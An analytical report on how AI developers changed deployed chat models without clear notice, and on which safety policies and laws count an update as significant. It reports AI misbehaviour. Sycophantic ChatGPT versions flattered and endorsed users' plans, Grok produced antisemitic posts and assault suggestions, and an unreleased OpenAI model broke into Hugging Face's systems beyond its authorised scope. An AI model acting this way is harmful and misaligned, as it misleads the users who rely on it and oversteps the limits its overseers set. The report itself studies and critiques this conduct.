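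This was the first mention of flattery in the model release notes since the rollback entry of April 29, 2025, exactly eighteen months earlier. It is unclear from the notice how the flattery reached users, given OpenAI's promise to make sycophancy tests part of its deployment process. The tests may have missed it, OpenAI may have seen it and judged it tolerable, or it may have appeared only after launch, for example through a new system prompt.

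The list of who gets the update is unusually precise. Free users had GPT-6 Luna and most paying users had GPT-6 Sol, so the update probably applied to Luna. Sol may have been left out because it was never as flattering, or because its fix wasn't ready. Since ChatGPT calls both models GPT-6, a free user and a paying user who compared answers might not realize they were talking to different models.

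OpenAI announced a change only to flattering language, though it may have changed the substance of the answers too. The distinction matters because Cheng and colleagues had found that endorsement, not warmth, affected people's judgment. If a model stops calling the ice-cream shop brilliant but still tells the woman to go ahead, it is less flattering but just as sycophantic. A shorter answer could even be worse for her if it leaves out the part about her savings.

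### Where and when the notices appeared

Anyone following all these changes would have had to check several places. OpenAI keeps one log for its models and another, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, for the whole product, and the two don't match. A copy of the product log from October 31, 2026 has an October 29 entry about usage allowances but none about flattery, and OpenAI's Armenian edition still had none on November 8. The product log does cover the arrival of GPT-6 in chats on October 7, which is missing from Releasebot's copy of the model log.

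The model log has other gaps. Copies from June and August 2026 include a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt but omit the launches of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 Instant. The August copy, saved sixteen days after the GPT-5.6 chat update, omits that update too. These launches were public, and several had blog posts and wide press coverage, but a user trying to find out why ChatGPT's answers changed on a particular day could read the whole log and miss the cause.

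OpenAI may have released one update without a notice. In the August system card, it compares Sol with the "GPT-5.5 Instant June Update", but neither copy of the model log has an entry for June. The name may refer to the May 28 update, which could have taken a few days to reach everyone. If it refers to a separate update, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model without recording the change in the log.

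The dates on notices aren't always the dates when people could first read them. In the February 4, 2026 entry, OpenAI acknowledged that it had made the change 25 days earlier. Other delays are less obvious. Releasebot recorded the October 29 notice about flattery the same day, but didn't record a Model Spec notice with the same date until November 6. It had recorded another new entry on November 2, so OpenAI probably added the Model Spec notice several days after October 29. This evidence is suggestive rather than certain, because Releasebot may check the log irregularly.

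OpenAI also edits old entries. Between June and August 2026, it corrected the grammar of two notices from 2025, one of them about the o4-mini rollback, without marking the changes. The edits were harmless, but they show that the log's current text can differ from what users could read at the time.

OpenAI gave more warning when it removed a model than when it changed one. It gave about two weeks' notice in the log before retiring GPT-4o, the model at the center of the April 2025 episode, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. In May 2026 it announced that it would remove o3 from ChatGPT after 90 days and GPT-4.5 after 30. These notices help people attached to a particular model. An update that keeps a model's name can also remove behavior someone relied on, but OpenAI generally didn't announce those updates in advance.

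### Revisions to the Model Spec

OpenAI documented changes to its Model Spec more fully than it did most changes to its models. It announced five revisions between September 2025 and October 2026, usually naming the new sections and often linking to a longer explanation.

The September 2025 revision included public input. OpenAI wrote prompts about situations where people might reasonably disagree on the best answer. Participants saw four possible answers to each prompt, one from GPT-4o and three written to cover a range of realistic opinions. They ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then compared their reasoning with its own principles. This process provides much more information than thumbs-up ratings, because participants could see the alternatives and had to say why they preferred an answer.

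Among other changes, the September revision added rules for models that act on a user's behalf. These models should stay within a scope the user has agreed to, and avoid or disclose side effects that can't be undone.

In October 2025, OpenAI extended the Spec's guidance on self-harm to signs of delusion and mania, and added a section on supporting people's ties to the real world. The revision came 24 days after OpenAI began releasing the retrained GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI usually describes the Spec as ahead of its models, but here the model seems to have changed first. That may have been justified, since a company that finds its model is harming people shouldn't wait for a document before changing it. But it meant users couldn't have learned of the new behavior from the Spec when the retrained model came out.

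The December 2025 revision added principles for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 OpenAI clarified how models should handle false premises. The October 2026 revision was the broadest. According to Releasebot's copy of the notice, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, respecting people's agency, and showing care. It also adjusted "some behavioral defaults", which it didn't name in the notice, and removed most of the detailed guidance on style. OpenAI explained its reasons in a blog post.

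Most of the updates OpenAI announced in 2026 were about style, and outsiders could compare them with the old style guidance. Removing that guidance makes sense if the aim is a document about principles, but if OpenAI next makes its models warmer or briefer, outsiders will have less public guidance on how warm or brief the models should be.

A revised document is easier to explain than a retrained model. The people who rewrite a section of the Spec know which sentences they changed and why, and anyone can compare the two versions. Nobody can tell how a model's behavior changed by reading its weights. Some difference between notices of Spec revisions and notices of model updates is therefore unavoidable. But OpenAI has tests that measure how well a model follows the Spec, as Guo and Wolfe showed in 2026, and it could have published those scores with each model update.

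### A model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI made its firmest known decision about a model's behavior in September 2026. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version in its Astra line of frontier models. The September 2025 revision of the Model Spec requires models to stay within their authorized scope, and the new version had not reliably done so in internal tests.

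This is the kind of decision that OpenAI promised in May 2025, because the objection was to the model's behavior as well as its capabilities. The company gave up the planned release of a flagship product, which is evidence that it is willing to block a launch over behavior.

It is weaker evidence about chat updates. A model that acts on its own and exceeds its authority can do serious damage within minutes, and testers can check fairly objectively whether it took a step nobody had allowed. Sycophancy does harm slowly, through answers that many people enjoy, and testers may disagree about where politeness ends. OpenAI may have rejected chat models for such faults without telling anyone, but there is no public example. It published a warning sign about a chat model before the model had reached everyone only once, with the self-harm result of August 2026, and it went ahead with the release.

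The decision also applied to only one model, not the whole generation. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6.1 Sol for coding and office work on September 29, the day after the Journal's report, and GPT-6.1 Terra in October. On November 17 it announced GPT-6.2 Astra for developers. OpenAI says in the notice, as Releasebot reproduces it, that the new model does better on demanding tasks and produces fewer output tokens, the units of text that developers pay for. It doesn't say there whether the model now stays within its authorized scope.

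## 2025 and 2026: unannounced changes at xAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek

Other developers have had trouble like OpenAI's, often without retraining a model. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can tag @grok in a post and get a public reply, so people quickly see the effects of a bad instruction.

### Who could edit Grok's prompt

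In February 2025, users who asked Grok to explain its reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed one employee who had thought the change would help. In a post he later deleted, Babuschkin added that the employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed the change when users pointed it out.

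At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, animals and taxes. There is no evidence that South Africa has organized killings of white farmers. Heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem lasted a few hours.

In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The statement did not quote the added text, but MLOps Community's *Prompt Deployment Goes Wrong* printed a passage that users believed to be part of it. The passage told Grok to reflect a certain perspective "even if the query is unrelated". If it is genuine, Grok was following its instructions when it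 answered a question about a pitcher's pay with a paragraph on South Africa. One user guessed that xAI's software had inserted the passage alongside each post rather than in the main system prompt.

xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its existing code review for prompts. According to IT-Online, the company promised further checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review, and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where people could comment on every change. Heise noted that xAI did not explain how someone had gained such access unnoticed.

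That month, Grok also said it was skeptical of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. xAI attributed this to the same modification, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. An instruction about South Africa alone seems unlikely to have had that effect, so either the added text covered more than users recovered or something else contributed.

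### Sixteen hours in July 2025

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt that instructed it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Musk announced that Grok had improved significantly and that users would notice a difference. On July 8 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Jewish Insider reports that it also gave detailed suggestions for breaking into a user's house and assaulting him.

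xAI blamed a software update rather than the new lines, which look like the obvious cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to software that feeds the bot began adding old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. the next day, a little over 16 hours later. It had noticed the bad replies that morning, so the bot stayed on for at least three more hours, even though xAI had promised a monitoring team in May.

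A repost of the full explanation, *Groks instructies*, lists eleven added instructions. Several were mundane, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a prompt to find out which ones matter, and blamed three instructions:

- to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of the post and reflect them in the reply
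- to reply just like a human and keep the reply engaging

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some cases in order to be engaging, and to go along with earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused. That is a value change in the sense used here, and it required no retraining. Two of the three lines are about manner rather than politics. The second line closely resembles the instruction to match the user's vibe that OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT's prompt in April. ChatGPT had mostly flattered people in private, whereas Grok was replying in public threads, some of which contained extremist posts.

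People at xAI disagreed about the cause. Lily Lim, the company's head of legal affairs, told lawmakers that the posts did not come from the underlying language model. But News From The States' *Bacon joins probe of Musk and Grok AI* quotes Musk as saying his team had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, and there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

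Both explanations may be partly right. A model trained partly on posts from X has learned from plenty of hateful text, and an instruction to match a thread's tone could lead it to produce similar text. xAI said that no other service using its models was affected. It also deleted the old instructions, simulated the threads that had led to the replies, and found that the problem was gone. This is good evidence that the old instructions triggered the replies, but it doesn't show whether the lines published that weekend made them worse. xAI also rolled back the published prompt for a time, which makes the two causes harder to separate.

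The episode showed that xAI had not fully kept its promise to publish its prompts. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in the history of Grok's published prompts. He thought xAI's manual publishing process was clearly inadequate, and suggested that the public copy update automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. That would help only if the copy included everything the software adds to a prompt, since the old instructions had come in through a code change.

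xAI says that before it connects a new model to the bot, it tests the model alone and then with the bot's prompt and tools, using the range of personas found on X. Such a test might well have caught the July 7 fault, but xAI didn't say whether it had run one on that update, which did not change the model. Afterward it added "pre-release processes" but did not describe them. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), lawmakers asked which of the checks promised in May the company had put in place, and whether its tests before either update had shown signs of trouble.

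### Political answers that followed the prompt

Because xAI had published Grok's system prompts, The New York Times could approximate older versions of the public bot. It used the API to ask Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, adding the system prompts that xAI had used at different times.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes two responses Grok gave when asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. With the May 16 prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June, Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" on this subject and promised a fix. With the July 6 prompt, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

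FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025) quotes the Times as finding that by July 11 the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination. A short instruction can therefore have a large effect that includes changes its writer did not want.

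xAI also sold businesses a version of Grok without these instructions, and it gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. That suggests the slant came mainly from the prompt and not from the weights. But the experiment depends on xAI's published record, so it would have missed at least one of the instructions that Grok was following on July 8.

Some edits that month came with a proper explanation. On July 15 xAI announced that when someone asked Grok 4, released on July 9, for its opinion, the model reasoned that it was xAI's model and searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with them. xAI added a line telling Grok to reach its own view instead, and linked to the new text (Willison, 2025).

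The Decoder reports that xAI made another edit the same day, restoring an earlier prompt that allowed "politically incorrect" answers. The announcement, as Willison quotes it, doesn't mention this edit.

### A silent rollout and a steadier bad answer

xAI later changed Grok by replacing the model itself. From November 1 to 14, 2025, it sent a growing share of traffic on its website, X and mobile apps to early versions of Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of November 17, calls this a "silent rollout". In blind comparisons on live traffic during those two weeks, users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time.

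Releasing a model gradually means a fault reaches fewer people at first, and users in a blind comparison shouldn't know which version they are judging. But xAI could have announced the trial without saying who was in it. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* notes that the safety report accompanying the release showed a marked rise in sycophancy. A preference test would tend to hide this problem. Unlike OpenAI in April, xAI had measured it and published the result, but by then some people had been using the model for two weeks.

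Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, researchers in Lisbon, happened to be testing Grok at the time. For *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), they asked models to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100 and reply with only a number. The statement followed accepted ideas about evolution with the claim that migration and mixing weaken a population's evolved solidarity. They treat this claim as pseudo-science, partly because genetic variation within ethnic groups is comparable to variation between them.

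The table gives the ratings from Grok 4, as labeled on the website and in the API.

| Dates in 2025 | Website: mean | Website: range | API: mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 27 to November 3 | 33.2 | 10 to 92 | 24.8 |
| November 8 to 11 | 71.0 | 70 to 75 | 24.8 |

Within two weeks, Grok's ratings on the website went from erratic to consistently high, while its ratings through the API did not change. Grok still rated an accepted statement about natural selection near 100 and a discredited one about inheritance near 0, so it had not started rating everything highly. xAI documented no version change at the time.

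Scarso and colleagues ran each API test 20 to 30 times but did not report how many times they ran the website tests in these two periods. They ran these tests by hand, in new chats from two accounts, and mention 15 runs for some models in later rounds. The first set of website ratings had a standard deviation of 30.6. With 15 runs, its mean would have a standard error of about 8 points, and a 38-point rise would be very unlikely to be chance. With only five runs, the standard error would be about 14 points and the rise would be less certain, though the sudden agreement between answers would still be striking.

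The study attributes the shift to a "silent patch". Its evidence is that on November 7 Musk reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. But the tests also took place largely during the silent rollout of Grok 4.1, which the study doesn't mention. Later that month, a model labeled Grok 4.1 Fast gave the same statement an average of 71.7 on the website and 74.8 through the API, and the older Grok 4 Fast gave it exactly 70 in all 20 API runs. These scores are close to the website's earlier ratings of 70 to 75. Perhaps the website was running a different model under Grok 4's name, and xAI hadn't changed Grok 4's instructions.

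Nobody outside xAI can tell which explanation is right. The study also can't support its abstract's claim that the change happened "overnight", because four days passed without tests between the two periods. It tested only one statement, so it is weak evidence about whether Grok had become more credulous in general.

### Faults of quality and changes of disposition

In another result from Lisbon, from February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast still rated the statement at 75 through the API, but its average on the website had fallen to 5.5. Of the 15 website answers, 13 were a bare 0 and the other two were 40 and 42. In one run, Grok answered 40 and then added a 0. Scarso and colleagues interpret these answers as a breakdown, since Grok's slower reasoning versions gave moderate scores on the same website and never a zero. Someone who saw only the average could easily mistake the drop for an improvement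 and conclude that xAI had taught the public version to reject pseudo-science.

A quality fault makes a model worse at its task, for example by garbling its output. A change in disposition can leave every answer fluent and consistent while changing which aim takes priority. An average score can't distinguish the two, but reading individual answers often can. A single update may also cause both, which would make it harder to fix.

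The case of Anthropic's Claude looks more like a difference in disposition. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the statement in all 15 runs on the website, explaining that a numerical score would lend scientific credibility to an ideologically loaded framing. Through the API, the same version gave a rating of 25 every time. Giving the user the requested number conflicted with not dignifying a bad argument, and the model resolved this differently on the website and through the API. A system prompt on the website may explain the difference, but the study couldn't test this.

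Anthropic's published prompts make such differences somewhat easier to trace. TechYes' *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* describes Anthropic and xAI as among the few major companies it checked that had made their system prompts public. But some Claude chats use unpublished versions, so if a relevant instruction didn't appear in the public text, that wouldn't rule out Claude having received it, as the missing line in Grok's prompt history shows.

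By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 rated the statement at 15 on the website without refusing. Scarso and colleagues regard the refusal as the most defensible response and say that it eroded within one version cycle, with no public documentation that they knew of. This is somewhat overstated, because they tested the immediate successor, Opus 4.5, through the API, where Opus 4.1 had never refused either. It is also debatable whether the later answer is worse, since a rating of 15 indicates that the claim has little support and a refusal does not. Still, someone who relied on Claude to reject such requests would have found that the newer version behaved differently.

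### DeepSeek's constant name

Claude users could at least see that the version number had changed. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used aliases in its API, much as OpenAI did with chatgpt-4o-latest. Abraham and Bucknall found that the name deepseek-chat had been available continuously since May 2024, while the model behind it had gone through several versions.

They cite one such step from DeepSeek's changelog. When DeepSeek introduced its V2.5 model, it kept the model names deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder for backward compatibility and upgraded both to V2.5. A company that had chosen and tested deepseek-coder was now using a different model, even if no one there had read the changelog.

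Backward compatibility in this sense guarantees only that a request will still get an answer, which may differ from the one the previous model would have given. If V2.5 had been more inclined than its predecessor to agree with users, every product built on either name would have become more agreeable at once. People using those products would have been even less likely than the developers to see DeepSeek's notice.

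DeepSeek was more open about this step than xAI was during its November rollout, because DeepSeek publicly named the new version. Anthropic also offers aliases, which, according to its documentation, "update over time". Such names are convenient for developers who always want the latest model, and most upgrades are probably improvements. The risk is greatest for developers who don't realize that the model behind the name can change.

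### What each label implied for review

The companies classed these changes in different ways, and each label led to a different kind of review.

| Change | How the developer classed it | Review or notice | Left unaddressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's prompt, May 2025 | Unauthorized act | Approval for prompt edits, published prompts, monitoring | What tests an approved edit must pass |
| Grok's old instructions, July 2025 | Bug | Deletion, new tests on the threads involved | Whether the published prompt contributed |
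| Grok 4's prompt, July 15, 2025 | Configuration | Public explanation and text | Measured effect on other answers |
| Grok 4.1, November 2025 | Upgrade | Preference tests, safety report | Notice to users during the rollout |
| deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder, move to V2.5 | Upgrade | Changelog entry | Products that depended on the old behavior |

xAI called the May change unauthorized and so treated it as a problem of who may edit a prompt. That was reasonable, since someone had bypassed the existing review. But the lines that xAI added to its published prompt over the July 4 weekend were presumably authorized, and they changed Grok's political answers anyway. Requiring a second person's approval protects against an employee acting alone, but it helps much less when the reviewer shares the editor's aim or when neither can predict from the wording what the model will do.

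Calling the problem a "bug" suggests a narrower repair, in which engineers find the faulty text and remove it. That repair worked for the old instructions, as far as xAI's own tests show. But the label also made it easier to avoid the question of how engaging or provocative the bot should be, which is a choice about values rather than a fault in the code.

Upgrades got more testing than prompt edits, at least at xAI, which published a safety report for Grok 4.1 but only the new wording for its July 15 edits. The company's risk framework, which took effect on June 30, 2026, partly keeps this distinction. It lists events that may lead xAI to evaluate a model again, including the release of an updated model and a serious incident (xAI, 2026). It does not list a change to the system prompt, although it counts system prompts among its safeguards. A prompt change could still qualify if xAI had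 reason to believe that it had materially altered the risk, but xAI would have to suspect this before testing for it.

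## Which updates laws and company safety policies count as significant

xAI is not the only developer with a written rule for when to re-examine a model it has already released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have such rules too, and the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that bear on the question. The people who wrote these texts were mostly worried about catastrophes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. They therefore tied most duties to how capable a model is, or to how much computation went into training it. The April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, was a change of a different kind.

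### OpenAI: a plausible chance of reaching a threshold

OpenAI issued version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe harm, on April 15, 2025, so it applied when the GPT-4o update came out later that month. The framework tracks three areas, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). For example, a model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat.

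The framework covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already dealt with in an earlier safeguards report. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- systems that act on their own and substantially extend what AI can do
- significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights, if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
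- incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

Only the last of these resembles a routine ChatGPT update, and a footnote narrows it. If OpenAI fine-tunes a model that it has already judged to be below High, the new version ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. The framework doesn't define "significant". The word "unexpectedly" is also a problem, because OpenAI would have to test an update to discover a gain it had not expected. The company has automated tests that are quick enough for frequent releases, but the framework requires them only for models it covers. In doubtful cases, a group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered, but someone first has to notice that the case is doubtful.

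### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's safety framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, but version 2 dropped it. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) described this as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI gave the narrower reason that persuasion did not meet its criteria for a tracked category. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible with the tools of 2021) and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

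OpenAI didn't say which criteria persuasion failed. The last criterion seems likely, since propaganda usually works slowly and people can rebut it. The company said it would deal with persuasion through the Model Spec, misuse investigations, and a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. It also promised to keep studying how its models affect people's emotional well-being.

The April update did not depend on anyone misusing ChatGPT, so bans and investigations, which are suited to catching a propagandist, are poorly suited to problems like it. The Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI can release a model that falls short of the Spec. When OpenAI reorganized the Spec in October 2026, it said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

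I doubt that the category OpenAI dropped just before the April update would have caught that update, and the category itself gives little reason to think so.

OpenAI's persuasion category covered a model's ability to change people's beliefs or get them to act. In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o at the bottom of "medium" in this category, which was low enough for release. A sycophantic model mostly confirms what people already think, so the sycophantic version of GPT-4o might even have scored lower than the previous version on a test of whether it can talk people out of an opinion.

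OpenAI has since found that its forecasts of capability can also fail. During a test in July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the next month it was rewriting the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* cites OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as Sol. This rule still depends on a judgment of capability, but it covers many more models. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework's Critical threshold to a new model.

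### Anthropic and Google DeepMind: compute, time and performance

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to have more measurable triggers. Under version 2.1, in force in April 2025, Anthropic had to assess a model's dangerous capabilities comprehensively if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to go through such an assessment. Either of two things would meet that standard:

- a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra computation
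- six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements

Anthropic used calendar time for the second because it had no better way to measure the combined effect of such improvements. The method is crude, but it doesn't require anyone to predict an update's effects, and it counts small updates together. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a six-month rule would have prompted a check after every two or three. But the check would have been for help with weapons and for automated AI research, and a model can become much more agreeable without getting better at either.

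In February 2026, with version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic switched to Risk Reports, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must explain how that model affects the latest report's analysis. The policy still sets a schedule but no longer uses the fourfold figure, and whether a model is "significantly more capable" is a matter of judgment.

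Google DeepMind has also replaced numerical triggers for evaluation with qualitative ones. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under version 3, from September 2025, it assesses a new frontier model before its first public release. It assesses later versions only if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and it gives no figure for "meaningful" or "material".

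OpenAI noted in 2025 that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before, so a rule based on compute alone might miss a dangerous model. But if the rule relies less on compute, outsiders can no longer check whether a company has followed it, because they would first have to agree on what counts as material.

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's framework also added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, resulting in severe harm. This is closer to sycophancy than anything on OpenAI's list. However, the threshold still depends on what a model can do, while the problem with the April update was how ChatGPT behaved without anyone asking it to manipulate people.

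### The European Union: one threshold for outsiders, another test for developers

The EU's AI Act defines "substantial modification" only for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The term means a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. After such a change, the provider must have the system assessed again. A general chatbot isn't normally considered high-risk.

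The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which cover chat models. Providers must keep their technical documentation up to date for regulators who request it and for companies that build on the model. The Act doesn't specify how large a change must be to require a revision. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents.

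Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, for instance, the modification would have to use more than 2 × 10²⁵. The threshold is indicative, and few companies that fine-tune a model for their own customers will come close to it.

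The one-third rule doesn't apply to OpenAI's updates of its own models. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large first training run, and anything the same provider does to it afterward counts as part of the same model. OpenAI therefore still has its duties when it describes an update as minor, and an update doesn't create a new model with new duties, however differently it behaves. Abraham and Bucknall add that the compute threshold mainly covers fine-tuning and leaves out many changes made around a model, such as a new system prompt.

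The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, is clearer about what an update requires of the original developer. Developers that sign it write a safety report on each model with systemic risk, and must update it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". One example is a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (what it has the means to do), including through further post-training. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before release.

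"Propensities" are tendencies, or dispositions, so the Code at least recognizes that a model can become riskier without becoming more capable. The corresponding passage of the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May 2026 to explain how it meets these laws, doesn't mention propensities. Its example is a model whose capabilities materially change through further post-training. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, but counts an update as unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed. OpenAI's summaries don't release it from the Code, but they suggest what its staff will look for.

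Even under the Code's wording, a change in a model's propensities matters only if it affects a systemic risk. The Code names four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for others. Manipulation is the closest to sycophancy, but the Code describes it as strategic distortion of what people believe or do, and a model that has only learned to please isn't obviously strategic. OpenAI sets out three tiers of severity for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. That may be true of organized influence campaigns, which leave traces across many accounts, but monitoring would be a weaker safeguard against an update whose flattery people enjoy.

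### California and New York: "substantially modified"

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring public notice of an update. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total. A model that took 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train would exceed the threshold after updates that used another 3 × 10²⁴.

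SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework that includes how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. OpenAI presents its governance framework as the document California requires, but the framework doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified". Its passage on updating reports is expressly about models subject to the EU's AI Act. In another passage, OpenAI says it "may" run lighter tests on certain occasions, including the release of an updated model. OpenAI may well apply its European criteria in California too, but the framework doesn't make this clear.

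This leaves the company to judge its own updates initially. California's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, so a court might eventually decide what the phrase means. The same framework has a firmer rule for changes to its own text, which requires OpenAI to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days.

A transparency report might not tell users much about an update like April's anyway, because a developer could comply fully with SB 53 without mentioning sycophancy. The report covers basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and large developers add a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage, and involves weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes by the model itself or loss of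 control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, including the compute threshold and the reports on new and substantially modified models. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's usual 15 days, but this difference doesn't clarify which updates count as significant.

Abraham and Bucknall find the same vagueness throughout this field. Rules depend on whether there has been a "material change", a "substantial modification" or "relevant changes", but they rarely tie these terms to any measured change in behavior.

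### The April 2025 update under each rule

Only one of these rules, OpenAI's own framework, applied to the April update. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and models already on the market, such as GPT-4o, have until August 2027 to comply. The table shows what each rule would probably have required if it had applied to OpenAI that week.

| Rule | New testing | Report | Notice to users |
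|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Almost certainly not | No | No |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.1 | Uncertain, and not for sycophancy | Only if tested | No |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | Probably not | In the next regular Risk Report, if at all | No |
| Google DeepMind's framework, version 3 | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| EU AI Act | Uncertain | Probably an update to technical documentation | No |
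| Commission's one-third threshold | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU Code of Practice | Uncertain | Uncertain, and to the regulator | No |
| California's SB 53 | No | Probably not | Only through a published report |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Probably not | Only through a published report |

The result is clearest for OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI could follow fully and still release the update. OpenAI had announced some gains in ability, but it had placed GPT-4o well below its High threshold and had released a stronger model, o3, the week before. It had no reason to expect a dangerous gain in ability, and as far as anyone knows there wasn't one.

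Anthropic's old policy is harder to apply because the result depends on when its six-month period begins. If it begins at the model's launch, the six months had passed, since GPT-4o had been out for eleven. If it begins at the last comprehensive assessment of any comparable model, OpenAI's tests of newer models would probably have restarted the period.

Under the Code of Practice, the answer depends on what OpenAI knew and when. The update was deliberate and, in hindsight, materially changed the model's propensities. Before release, OpenAI might not have had reasonable grounds to expect this, despite its testers' doubts. By Sunday it had much better grounds, but it began withdrawing the model on Monday. A regulator would also have had to accept that flattery could be a systemic risk. The case would be stronger if the update had led to a death or serious harm to someone's health, which providers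 must report under the Act as a serious incident.

California's law might not have covered GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train the model, but outside estimates put it below the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Even if the law had applied, the update would have counted only if OpenAI had called it a substantial modification, which seems unlikely because OpenAI considered it subtle.

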